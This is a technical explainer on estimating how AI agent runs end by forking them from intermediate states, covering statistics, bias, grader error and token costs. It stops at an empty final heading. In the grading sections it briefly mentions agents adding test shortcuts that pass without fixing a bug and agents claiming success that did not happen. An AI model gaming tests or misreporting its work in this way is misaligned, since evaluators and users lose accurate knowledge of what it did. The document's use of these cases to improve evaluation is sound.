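# Estimating how an AI agent's run will end by resampling from intermediate states

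## What it means to resample the rest of an agent's run

Resampling from an intermediate state means stopping an AI agent's run partway, copying its state, and letting the agent continue from that copy many times. The share of continuations that end in success, failure or harm estimates how likely each ending was from that point. The statistics are those of ordinary random sampling, but copying the state is difficult because the agent may work for hundreds of steps, changing files, databases and websites.

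An agent here is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with its sampling settings and the software around it. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and the project's own tests grade the fix. At each step the model writes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the environment returns a result. The environment is everything the agent acts on, including files, running processes, databases, websites, and real or simulated users. The run takes 60 steps. Its trajectory is the full record, from the task to the last result.

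The first 30 steps of that record are a prefix. The evaluator forks the run there by starting 20 separate runs from the same prefix and environment state. Each of these runs is called a continuation and goes from step 30 to the end of the episode. Continuations differ in length as well as content, so one may finish at step 41 and another may reach the step limit. The tests pass in 14 of the 20 continuations, so the estimated chance of success from step 30 is 14/20, or 0.70.

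The evaluator counts the outcome, which is the graded result of a finished run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from what the agent says it did. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### The two halves of a fork

A usable fork needs the model's full context and the state of the environment, both from the same moment. The context is the text the model receives before choosing its next action: the instructions, the earlier actions and results, and whatever reasoning the software keeps.

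Common developer tools often restore only the agent's conversation or only its files. Anthropic states in the documentation for its Claude agent-building kit that forking a session "branches the conversation history, not the filesystem". If the 20 continuations forked in this way shared a working directory, edits by one would appear in the files of the others. The same kit has a separate function for rewinding files, but it leaves the conversation unchanged, and Anthropic notes that it generally misses changes the agent made through shell commands. An agent that resumed after such a rewind would have edits in its context that are no longer in the files.

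Research systems store the environment's state and the history so far together. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a paper on letting agents undo their steps, describes saving both in a checkpoint before each action. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) further divide the environment's state into files and runtime state, such as running processes, in *Belayer*, a system for recovering from crashes during training. They treat a prefix as ready for recovery only once the system has captured both kinds of state between two actions and linked them to the matching context.

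One of their examples shows why a mismatch is worse than a crash. They injected an out-of-memory error into an agent's environment, and the model received it as an ordinary tool result. The model treated the error as part of the task, changed its next action, and never got to the real bug. A bad fork can do similar damage, because the continuation still runs to the end and receives a grade even though it continues a different run from the one intended.

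There is also a less obvious item to copy. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) includes the remaining horizon in the state from which an agent decides. If the coding agent has a limit of 60 steps, each continuation should get the 30 that are left. A fresh allowance of 60 would give it time to recover from mistakes that the original run could not have afforded, and the success share would come out too high. (Evaluators rebuild the environment either from a stored snapshot or by replaying the recorded actions, and the choice affects how faithful the copy is.)

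### How much identical runs vary

A finished run gives one outcome, which is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how weak this evidence is, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues graded by unit tests. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and tested each combination at two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, or word fragment. One setting was the temperature suggested by the model's developers, and the other was zero, at which the model should always choose the most likely token. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

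The ten runs of each configuration had identical settings, yet the best and worst differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. At temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, and in no configuration was it lower than at the suggested temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues point to small differences introduced by limited numerical precision, parallel computation and request batching in the systems that serve the models, and to further differences that the environment can introduce.

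The difference is only a point or two because each score is an average over 500 tasks, in which good luck on one task largely cancels bad luck on another. The variation within a single task is far larger. DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time. The difference, about 37%, is the share of tasks on which five identical attempts would be expected to include both successes and failures.

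Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task diverge early, often within the first few percent of the tokens. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler of the two scaffolds, the median first difference was at token 5, about 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, it was at token 56. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how a class in the Django web framework behaves. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run planned to search for the class and the other planned to check the source code. The run that planned to search for the class looked in a single file, later put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

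The finding implies that a new run from the start will practically never pass through the same step 30 again, so anyone who wants to see what else could follow from that step has to fork the run there. It doesn't show that the first percent of a run settles how it ends, because the measure counts any difference in wording, including differences that lead to the same command and the same fix.

On longer tasks, runs from the same state can end very differently. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a browser, with average runs of 140 to 324 steps depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one personnel workflow three times from the same reset state and earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points. Shi and colleagues attribute such gaps to "bifurcation points", moments such as the choice between retrying a failed operation and moving on,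 after which an unlucky run may have too few steps left to recover. This explanation is plausible given the records, but they did not test it by forking runs. An evaluator could test it by forking just before and just after a suspected point and comparing the shares of forks that succeed.

Not every task behaves like this. For *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the evaluators ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times. Of 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs but failed in others. The evaluators had chosen a mid-range model to expose this variation. A stronger model's results would presumably vary less on the same scenarios, but more on harder ones.

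Graded scores vary between repeated runs, just as pass/fail results do. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws.

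### The conditional success probability

The quantity behind the 14 out of 20 has a standard definition. Write h for the prefix, taken to include the environment state that goes with it. The conditional success probability is

V(h) = P(success | h),

the chance that a run ends in success, given that it has reached h. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, a method for training agents, use this definition with the agent held fixed. "Success" can stand for any outcome that a grader can recognise, including a harmful one.

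Two sources of chance enter V(h): the agent's choices and the environment's responses. From h, the agent takes action u with probability π(u | h), and the environment then returns result o with probability P(o | h, u). Each pair of action and result leads to a longer prefix with its own V, and V(h) is the average over all of them:

V(h) = Σ π(u | h) · P(o | h, u) · V(h, u, o).

Suppose that at step 30 the coding agent runs the full test suite half the time and submits its fix untested the other half. It succeeds in 90% of cases when it runs the tests and 50% when it doesn't, so V(h) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

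Since π appears in the formula, V(h) depends on the agent as well as the prefix. A different model, or the same model at another temperature, has a different V(h) at the same prefix. *ProAct* (2026), another training method, generates continuations with a policy that acts at random, because averaging many continuations by the language model itself would give an unbiased estimate but take too much computation. The random policy gives a quick estimate of the state's value, but for a random player rather than for the language model.

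*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves, for runs that include environment transitions, that the average over any number of continuations is an unbiased estimate of the true conditional value if each continuation starts from the restored fork state and follows the same policy. The proof assumes that the choice of fork point depends only on the original trajectory and not on how the new continuations turn out. For a related reason, the original run's ending should be left out of the average. Evaluators often pick a run because it failed, and counting that failure would lower the estimated share of successes. A single estimate can still be imprecise, and with 20 continuations the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way.

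### Three questions, and other ways to answer them

The most direct use of a fork is to estimate how a particular run would probably have ended. The run may have stopped at step 30 because a server crashed, or it may have failed at step 60 and its developers may want to know whether the cause lay in the first half. In both cases V(h) is the quantity to estimate, and a value of 0.70 would suggest that the run was still going fairly well at the halfway point.

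The agent's overall success rate on the task can differ from V(h). It is V at the start of the run, before any action, and it equals the average of V(h) over all the prefixes the agent might have reached by step 30. Suppose the agent spends those steps on the right part of the code in half of its runs, with V(h) = 0.7 from there, and on the wrong part in the other half, with V(h) = 0.1. Its overall success rate is then 0.4. A thousand continuations from the good prefix would give a precise estimate of the 0.7 but would not help estimate the 0.4. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in agents' scores into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task. Forking further divides the inconsistency within a task into variation from before the fork and variation from after it. Running more continuations from one prefix reduces only the uncertainty from after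 the fork.

Rare outcomes are easier to estimate by forking runs at several stages, a method statisticians call splitting. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in one run out of 10,000. Twenty continuations from an ordinary prefix will almost certainly include no deletions. But suppose also that one run in 100 obtains the password to the live database, and that one in 100 continuations from that stage deletes the data. Multiplying these two rates gives one in 10,000. About a thousand runs at each stage would produce roughly ten cases of each event, while observing ten deletions in full runs would take about 100,000 runs.

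A simpler way to estimate the overall success rate is the full-run repeat, a new run from the start of the task. Repeats are independent of one another and need only a clean starting state, not a copy of a half-changed environment. They are usually the better choice when the overall rate is all anyone wants to know. However, they cannot show how likely a given run was to succeed from step 30, and each one has to redo the first 30 steps.

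A trained predictor avoids running the remaining steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes one that reads a partial run, halts it once its confidence is high enough, and records the prediction as the task's score. Such a prediction relies on patterns learned from other runs, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the question of how much accuracy remains when comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. A predictor that had only learned to recognise hard tasks could do well across a benchmark and still be useless for distinguishing partial runs that will succeed from those that will fail. Forking holds the task and the first 30 steps constant, but it requires running every continuation to its end.

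## What a set of continuations tells about one prefix

The procedure for estimating V(h) at one prefix has five steps:

1. Fix the agent's settings, the step limit, the grading rule and the number of continuations, n, before looking at any results.
2. Restore the context and the environment as they stood at the end of h.
3. Let the agent continue to the end of the episode, with new random draws for the model and for anything random in the environment.
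4. Grade the ending, and repeat from step 2 until there are n graded endings.
5. Divide the number of successes, s, by n.

The estimate is V̂(h) = s/n, which is 14/20 = 0.70 in the running example.

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) apply the same estimator to single answers. They show a language model a medical case with some of the evidence left out, sample several diagnoses, and use the share that are correct to estimate the chance of success given that evidence. They chose this over checking whether the required facts are present because a model sometimes gets the diagnosis right from what it already knows. The same evidence can also be enough for one model and too little for another, just as V(h) depends on the agent.

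### Why the estimate is unbiased

Each graded ending is 1 or 0, and its expected value is V(h) by definition. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so s/n equals V(h) on average for any n. The proposition in *Branching On-Policy Distillation* covers any quantity with a finite average over continuations, so the same argument applies to scores, costs and step counts.

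The proof doesn't assume that the continuations are independent, but the variance falls in proportion to 1/n only if they are. If all 20 continuations reused one random seed on a perfectly repeatable server, they would all end the same way. The estimate would always be 0 or 1, though it would still be right on average over many such experiments. Weaker correlation is more likely in practice, for example when all the continuations query the same live website during an outage. If every pair of grades has correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 20 draws and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 7 independent draws.

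Stopping early biases the estimate. An evaluator who draws continuations until the first success, then reports one success divided by the number of runs, will report 0.69 on average when V(h) is 0.5. Discarding continuations that begin the same way as the original run also distorts the result, since the agent's most likely next action contributes to V(h) like any other. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* keeps such continuations for the related reason that they can still diverge later.

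### The margin of error

The standard error of the estimate is √(V(h)(1 − V(h))/n). Substituting the observed share, 0.70, for the unknown V(h) gives √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.10, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.90. This simple interval is poor when n is small. After 20 successes in 20 runs, its width would be zero, even though V(h) could still be below 1. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by including every value of V(h) that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from that value. It runs from 0.48 to 0.85 for 14 successes in 20 runs, and from 0.84 to 1 for 20 in 20.

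More draws narrow the interval slowly. Near V = 0.5, where the margin is widest, 20 draws give about ±22 percentage points and 100 draws give about ±10. Getting to ±5 takes about 384 draws (1.96² × 0.25/0.05²).

Comparing two prefixes takes more draws again, because both estimates carry error. Suppose 14 of 20 continuations succeed from step 30 and 9 of 20 from step 31. The estimated fall is 25 points, but its standard error is 15, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 55 points to a rise of 5. The evaluator could not yet conclude that step 31 did any harm. (Whether to spend a fixed budget on more prefixes or on more continuations of each depends on what both cost.)

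### Scores and several kinds of ending

When the grader gives a score, the estimate is the mean score of the n continuations, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. A few runs give an imprecise estimate if the scores vary widely. The three *SaaS-Bench* scores of 0, 6 and 19 out of 28 points have a mean of 8.3 with a standard error of 5.6. With only three runs, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the margin is ±24 points and the interval covers the whole scale.

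Very different sets of results can also have the same mean. An average of 12 points could come from runs that all earn 12, or from runs where half earn 0 and half earn 24. Where the difference matters, the evaluator can group the endings by type and estimate the share of each.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics and science questions. They stop a model's written reasoning every 16 tokens, draw 16 continuations from each stopping point with the original run's sampling settings, and record the share of continuations that give each final answer. They count outputs without a readable answer as a separate category.

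That extra category is worth copying. Suppose 14 of the coding agent's 20 continuations pass, 3 fail and 3 reach the step limit without submitting anything. Dropping the last three would give 14/17, or 0.82, which is the success rate of runs that submit a fix. If the evaluator's own server crashes for reasons unrelated to what the agent was doing, the evaluator can replace that run, since the crash isn't part of the agent's performance.

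With 16 draws, the shares move in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and an ending with a 5% chance will be missing from 44% of such samples. The leading answer can also change by luck. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count how often it changes from one stopping point to the next. If two answers were equally likely throughout, two independent sets of 16 draws would give different results 64% of the time, where the possible results are a lead for either answer or a tie. Some of the switching they count is presumably this kind of noise, which will be greatest where two answers are closely matched.

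### The average over many prefixes

V(h) differs from prefix to prefix, but its average does not depend on where the evaluator forks. Let the agent make full runs, and stop each one after t steps. Each prefix h then turns up with its natural probability P(h), and

Σ P(h) · V(h) = Σ P(h) · P(success | h) = P(success).

The right-hand side is the full-run success rate, which does not depend on t. In the earlier example, half the prefixes at step 30 had V(h) = 0.7 and half had 0.1, so the average was 0.4. By step 50 most values will have moved closer to 0 or 1, but their average will still be 0.4.

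The identity requires on-policy prefixes, and prefixes that another model wrote need separate treatment. It also requires counting every run, including those that finish before step t. Each of those is a complete prefix with a V of exactly 1 or 0. Suppose 40% of runs end before step 30 and 90% of those succeed, while half of the runs that reach step 30 succeed. The full-run success rate is then 0.66. An evaluator who forks only the runs that reach step 30 will find an average of 0.50, and might mistake the 16-point gap for an effect of forking.

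The fork can come at an event, such as the agent's first edit to a file, instead of at a fixed step, as long as the rule for placing it uses only what has happened so far. Runs in which the agent never edits a file stay in the average with their final outcomes.

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a method for training language models on mathematics problems, uses the same identity for the opposite purpose. It restarts hard problems from the middle of earlier attempts. Since the full-run rate is an average over prefixes, at least one prefix of any given length must do at least as well as a fresh start. The method looks for such a prefix by choosing one that the model wrote with low average uncertainty about the next token. In a check on 600 prefixes from hard problems, this uncertainty had a within-problem correlation of −0.229 with the prefix's success rate. The correlation is weak,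 but choosing prefixes this way still tends to raise their average success rate above the full-run rate. This is useful in training, but in an evaluation it would make the agent look better than it is.

Evaluators can also use the identity to test their setup. They can fork a random sample of full runs and compare the average of the estimates with the success rate of the full runs. If the two differ by more than sampling error allows, the restored state or the settings are probably wrong.

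### Choosing prefixes by how the run ended

Evaluators often fork failed runs because they want to understand the failures. The estimate for each prefix remains unbiased, since the choice of prefix depends only on the original run, but the average over the chosen prefixes no longer estimates the full-run rate.

Take the prefixes with V(h) of 0.7 and 0.1 again. Runs from the good prefixes fail 30% of the time and runs from the bad ones 90% of the time, so three quarters of all failed runs went through a bad prefix. The average V(h) among failed runs is 0.25, and among successful runs it is 0.625. In general, with p for the full-run rate and Var(V) for the variance of V(h) across prefixes,

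average V(h) among successful runs = p + Var(V)/p,

average V(h) among failed runs = p − Var(V)/(1 − p).

An evaluator who forks only successful runs will therefore see the success rate fall from 100% to 62.5%. The rate falls because some of those runs succeeded by luck, not because forking made success less likely.

The share of failed runs that could still have succeeded depends heavily on the task. In the training runs of *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, at least one new continuation succeeded for 42.7% of failed attempts at mathematics problems, but only 5.0% of those on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

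Choosing a prefix by its own estimate biases that estimate. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 continuations from each of ten prefixes, and the true value V(h) is 0.5 at all of them. The highest of the ten estimates will be 0.67 on average. An evaluator who selects the best or worst prefix this way needs to estimate its value again from new continuations before reporting it.

If a run was picked because it failed, its original ending is guaranteed to be a 0, so counting it would bias the estimate downward. With 20 continuations, 14/20 (0.70) would become 14/21 (0.67). With only four, the expected estimate would fall from 0.70 to 0.56. The original ending would be a valid extra draw if the choice of run and fork point didn't depend on what happened after the fork, but establishing that is rarely worth the effort for one more draw.

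### A reported drop after resampling

One published result is hard to reconcile with the averaging identity. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, find that a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point, usually shrinks as a text goes on. To test whether the text is by then limited to one line of reasoning, they took answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, cut them at the 25th or the 200th token, and sampled new continuations. They report substantial drops in accuracy at both positions, conclude that branching late lowers accuracy, and advise branching early.

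Sampling a new continuation from the same model at the same settings replaces one random ending of h with another. If the answers weren't specially selected, the expected accuracy is therefore the same with and without the fork, whether the fork is at token 25, token 200 or anywhere else, and however strongly the prefix favors one answer. If the drop is more than sampling noise, either the prefixes were an unusual selection or something changed between the original answers and the continuations. Yang and colleagues' three-step description of the procedure doesn't include how the answers were chosen or the sampling settings for the continuations, and both could matter.

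If they forked only correct answers, accuracy would fall from 100% for the reason given above. A change in sampling settings could account for several points. In their own comparison on MMLU's science and engineering questions, the same model scored 66.3% at temperature 0.6 with the least likely tokens excluded, and 59.7% at temperature 1.0 with no tokens excluded.

However, neither explanation fits well if the drop is larger at the later position, as the advice to branch early suggests. Among correct answers, V(h) tends to rise towards 1 as the answer proceeds, so later forks should lose less. Looser sampling settings should also do less harm when there is less text left to write. A drop that grows with position would be better explained by selecting failed answers, by leaving out answers that end before token 200, or by an error in how the software passed the prefix back to the model. Forking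 every answer with unchanged settings, and including a "fork" at token 0 as a control, would settle the question.

The advice to branch early can still be right, for another reason. Commitment reduces the variety among continuations of one prefix, which matters when the goal is at least one good answer out of several. If full runs succeed 40% of the time, five of them include at least one success 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Five continuations of a single prefix, whose V(h) is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.1, include one only 70% of the time, even though the average success rate per attempt is also 40%.

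### When the grader is wrong

So far the calculations have treated each grade as the truth. What s/n actually estimates is the chance that a run from h passes the grader, and Li and colleagues write the grader into their definition of success for this reason. Suppose the grader passes a share f of the runs that really failed, and fails a share m of the runs that really succeeded. The expected value of the estimate is then

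V(h) · (1 − m) + (1 − V(h)) · f.

With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.20 and a miss rate of m = 0.05, a prefix whose true value is 0.70 is estimated at 0.725, and one whose true value is 0.10 is estimated at 0.275. The first estimate is about right, but the second is nearly three times the true value, and the gap between the two prefixes shrinks from 60 points to 45. Sampling more continuations narrows the interval around each estimate but doesn't correct this error. False alarms inflate the estimate by the largest factor when the outcome is rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, and the grader catches all of those but also flags one harmless run in 100, the estimate will be about eleven times the true rate.

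An evaluator who knows f and m can correct for the grader's errors by computing (s/n − f)/(1 − m − f). The correction widens the margin of error, in this example by a third. The evaluator has to estimate both rates by checking a sample of runs by hand, preferably continuations of the same prefix, because these tend to resemble one another. If by step 30 the agent had already added a shortcut that makes the tests pass without fixing the bug, the grader could be wrong about nearly every continuation, even if its error rate across the whole benchmark is low.

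### The chance that remains at the last turn

A set of continuations can also show how well any predictor could do from the same prefix. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a model to tell successful runs from failed ones by their actions and observations. The model did worst on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a "doctor" agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. They wanted to know whether the information in the prefix determined the outcome at all.

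For each agent model, the researchers took 20 scenarios with 10 runs each, where some of the runs had succeeded and others had failed. For every run, they rebuilt the doctor's context up to the final turn and had the same model write that turn ten times at the original temperature. This produced 2,000 new diagnoses per model, which they graded with the benchmark's own grader. Only the last message was new, so they did not have to restore an environment.

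They express the result as a limit on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best possible predictor would know V(h) exactly and use it as the score, but it would still make mistakes, since a run with V(h) = 0.7 sometimes fails and one with 0.1 sometimes succeeds. Its AUROC is

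1/2 + E|V − V′| / (4p(1 − p)),

where E|V − V′| is the average difference in V(h) between two randomly drawn prefixes and p is the overall success rate. For the example with 0.7 and 0.1, this comes to 0.5 + 0.3/0.96, or 0.81. Even perfect knowledge of the state at step 30 would not allow a better ranking.

Gill and colleagues computed the ceiling within each scenario, using the share of correct diagnoses among the ten as V(h):

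| Model | Runs with the same grade all ten times | Runs with more than 20% and less than 80% correct | AUROC ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% | 0.887 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% | 0.994 |

The first three are the models in their main experiments, where their predictor reached between 0.78 and 0.87 on AgentClinic. Chance in the final turn therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the shortfall from 1. The comparison is rough because they tested the predictor on a different selection of scenarios. GPT-5.6-Terra nearly always reached the same verdict from the same interview, so the low ceilings come from the weaker models, not the benchmark.

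The shares in the table apply to scenarios with mixed outcomes, which Gill and colleagues chose because the result was in doubt. Ten draws also give only a noisy estimate of V(h). A run with V(h) = 0.9 has a 35% chance of ten correct diagnoses in a row, and would then count as fully settled. This noise makes the runs look more different from one another than they are, which raises the computed ceiling. If V(h) were 0.5 for every run, no predictor could do better than 0.5, but the same calculation from ten draws would give 0.68. The true limits are therefore probably somewhat lower than the reported ones, and would be lower still for a predictor that must judge the run earlier, when the agent still has questions to ask and tests to order.

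## What it costs and how to divide the budget

The cost of a continuation comes from the tokens the agent generates, the context it rereads before every action, the tools and machines it uses, and the grading of its ending. Rereading usually accounts for most of the tokens, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the software has to resend the whole history, which grows with every step.

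Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to the model and each call adds 4,000 tokens to the context. The model reads 4,000 tokens on the first call, 8,000 on the second and 400,000 on the last, for a total of 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20.2 million input tokens. Calls 51 to 100 account for 15.1 million of these, so a continuation from the halfway point makes half as many calls as a full run but still uses about 75% as many input tokens.

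Real runs show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified and found that input tokens drove the cost, even with discounts for repeated text. *TokenCast* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model answered a question about long documents in its first call but could not save the answer because a file of that name already existed. Fixing this took five more calls of roughly 130,000 input tokens each, and input made up 99.7% of all tokens in the run. A fork after the first call would have saved only a sixth of the input tokens.

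The cost also varies between continuations. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and token use could differ by a factor of 30. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs, failed attempts cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. This is another reason to fix the number of continuations in advance rather than the amount to spend. If 20 continuations start together and the evaluator stops when the money runs out, the short successes will have finished but many of the long failures won't have, so the success share will be too high.

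### What caching saves

Providers charge less for text they have just processed. With prompt caching, a provider can reuse its stored computation for the opening part of a request if that part exactly matches the start of an earlier one. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price, and the fraction is lower for some newer models. The table gives prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* page as of December 2026 and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page as of November 2026. A cache write is the charge for storing new text, and the times show how long it stays stored.

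| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Short cache write | Long cache write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $5 (5 minutes) | $8 (1 hour) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $10 (5 minutes) | $16 (1 hour) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $12.50 (30 minutes) | $25 (12 hours) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $2.50 (30 minutes) | $5 (12 hours) |

If Claude Opus 5.5 generates 1,000 tokens in each call, the 100-call run costs $82.80 without caching, nearly all of it for reading. With caching, the run costs $7.96: $2.00 to store 0.4 million new tokens, $3.96 to re-read 19.8 million and $2.00 to generate 100,000. A continuation from call 51 costs $61.40 without caching, or 74% of a full run, and $4.98 with caching, or 63%. The percentage falls because caching makes the long contexts of the later calls a smaller part of the bill.

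Each continuation costs $4.98, so the 20 needed for a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points cost about $100, and the 384 needed for a margin of 5 points cost about $1,900.

These figures assume that the prefix is still in the cache. If it has expired, the first continuation has to store the 200,000 tokens again, which costs $1.00 instead of the $0.04 for reading them. The other 19 can then read the stored copy, provided they start after the first has written it and before it expires. Google Cloud's *prompt caching* documentation for Claude gives a lifetime of five minutes that restarts with each access. Continuations that run side by side can therefore keep the shared prefix cached, but the tokens a continuation has added since the fork can expire while it waits for a ten-minute test suite.

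Small changes to the text can also prevent caching. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of caching in about 500 sessions of agents doing web research. The uncached sessions had a random identifier at the start of the instructions. Caching lowered the bill by 41 to 80%, depending on the model, and most of the saving came from a fixed 10,000-token set of instructions. The paper warns that timestamps, session identifiers and changing tool definitions also break the cache. Software that writes the current time or a new session number at the top of each continuation would make all 20 store the prefix separately, adding about $19 in the example. It would also give the agent a slightly different context from the original run's.

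According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, input and cache prices double for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. In the example, the higher prices apply to the last 32 calls and raise the second half's share of the input bill from 70% to 80%.

Cutting old tool results out of the context can raise costs instead of lowering them. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. In a fork, such cuts would also change the prefix, and therefore the V(h) that the evaluator wants to estimate.

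Machine time often costs much less than tokens. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour while an agent session runs on its managed service. OpenAI charges $0.03 to $1.92 for a 20-minute container session, depending on memory. But an hour in the largest container would cost $5.76, more than the tokens for the continuation above. Both companies also charge for some tools, including $10 per thousand web searches.

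Grading with unit tests costs only machine time. A language model that grades by reading the whole 400,000-token trajectory would add $1.60 at Opus 5.5's input price, or $0.80 through Anthropic's batch service, which halves prices for work that can wait. The agent itself is a poor fit for the batch service, since each of its calls depends on the result of the last. (Saving and restoring the environment takes time as well, which depends on the method of restoring it.)

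### More prefixes or more continuations

An evaluator with a fixed budget can estimate the agent's overall success rate, p, from many prefixes with few continuations each or from few prefixes with many. Suppose the agent makes m independent runs up to the fork point, and the evaluator draws n continuations from each. The estimate of p is the fraction of the mn continuations that succeed.

Its error comes partly from the luck of the prefixes and partly from the luck of the continuations. Let B be the variance of V(h) between prefixes, and let W be the average of V(h)(1 − V(h)), the variance within a prefix. The estimate for a single prefix then has variance B + W/n. Averaging over m independent prefixes divides this by m:

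Var = B/m + W/(mn).

B and W add up to p(1 − p), the variance of a single full run's outcome. Moving the fork later shifts variance from W to B, because more of the outcome is settled by the time the run reaches the fork.

Now let c₁ be the cost of reaching the fork and c₂ the cost of one continuation. A budget C pays for m = C/(c₁ + nc₂) prefixes, which gives

Var = (B + W/n)(c₁ + nc₂)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n. One is Bc₂n, which grows with n, and the other is Wc₁/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

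best n = √((c₁/c₂) × (W/B)).

Extra continuations are worth buying when prefixes are expensive and when much of the outcome is still open at the fork.

If an agent's V(h) at the fork is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, its overall success rate is 0.5, B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. A hundred full runs give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5.0 percentage points. With a fork halfway through the run, measured by cost, the best n is √(16/9) = 1.33. But n must be a whole number, and neither 1 nor 2 improves on full runs. Setting n = 1 is the same as making full runs, and n = 2 gives a standard error of 5.05 points on the same budget.

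When the fork comes at 90% of a full run's cost, c₁/c₂ is 9 and the best n is 4. Each prefix with its four continuations costs as much as 1.3 full runs, so a budget of 100 full runs covers about 77 prefixes. The standard error falls to √(0.13/77), or about 4.1 points. Repeating full runs instead would take 148 runs to reach the same standard error.

The 90% has to be a share of cost, not of calls. At the cached Opus 5.5 prices above, the last ten of 100 calls make up 14.5% of the bill, so a fork after call 90 would cut the standard error only to about 4.3 points.

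Gupta and Juneja (2026), in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*, derive the general version with many fork points. They study random processes such as those behind asset-price models and image generators, not language-model agents. In their formula, too, the variance that arises at each stage is divided by the number of paths simulated through it. When a path takes the same compute at every stage, the best number of paths for a stage is proportional to the square root of the variance that arises there, except that forking can only add paths. In many of their experiments, this reduced the average error by 12 to 26% compared with independent full paths on the same budget. The 18% reduction in the example is in that range, which suggests that even well-planned forking brings only moderate gains when estimating an overall average.

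An evaluator seldom knows B and W beforehand but can estimate them with a pilot. Gupta and Juneja likewise spend part of the budget on learning the variances and the rest on the resulting plan. Suppose a pilot with 20 prefixes and five continuations each gives 20 success shares with a variance of 0.122. Some of that variance comes from chance differences among the five continuations. To remove this part, the evaluator averages V̂(h)(1 − V̂(h)) over the prefixes, divides by n − 1 and subtracts the result from 0.122. If the average is 0.128, the correction is 0.128/4 = 0.032, which leaves 0.090 for B. With 20 prefixes this estimate is rough, so the evaluator can use it to tell whether the best n is 1 or 4, but probably not whether it is 3 or 4.

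The standard error of the final result has to be calculated from the spread of the m prefix averages. The 77 prefixes in the example produce 308 endings, and treating those as independent runs would give a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 4.1.

### When forking saves money

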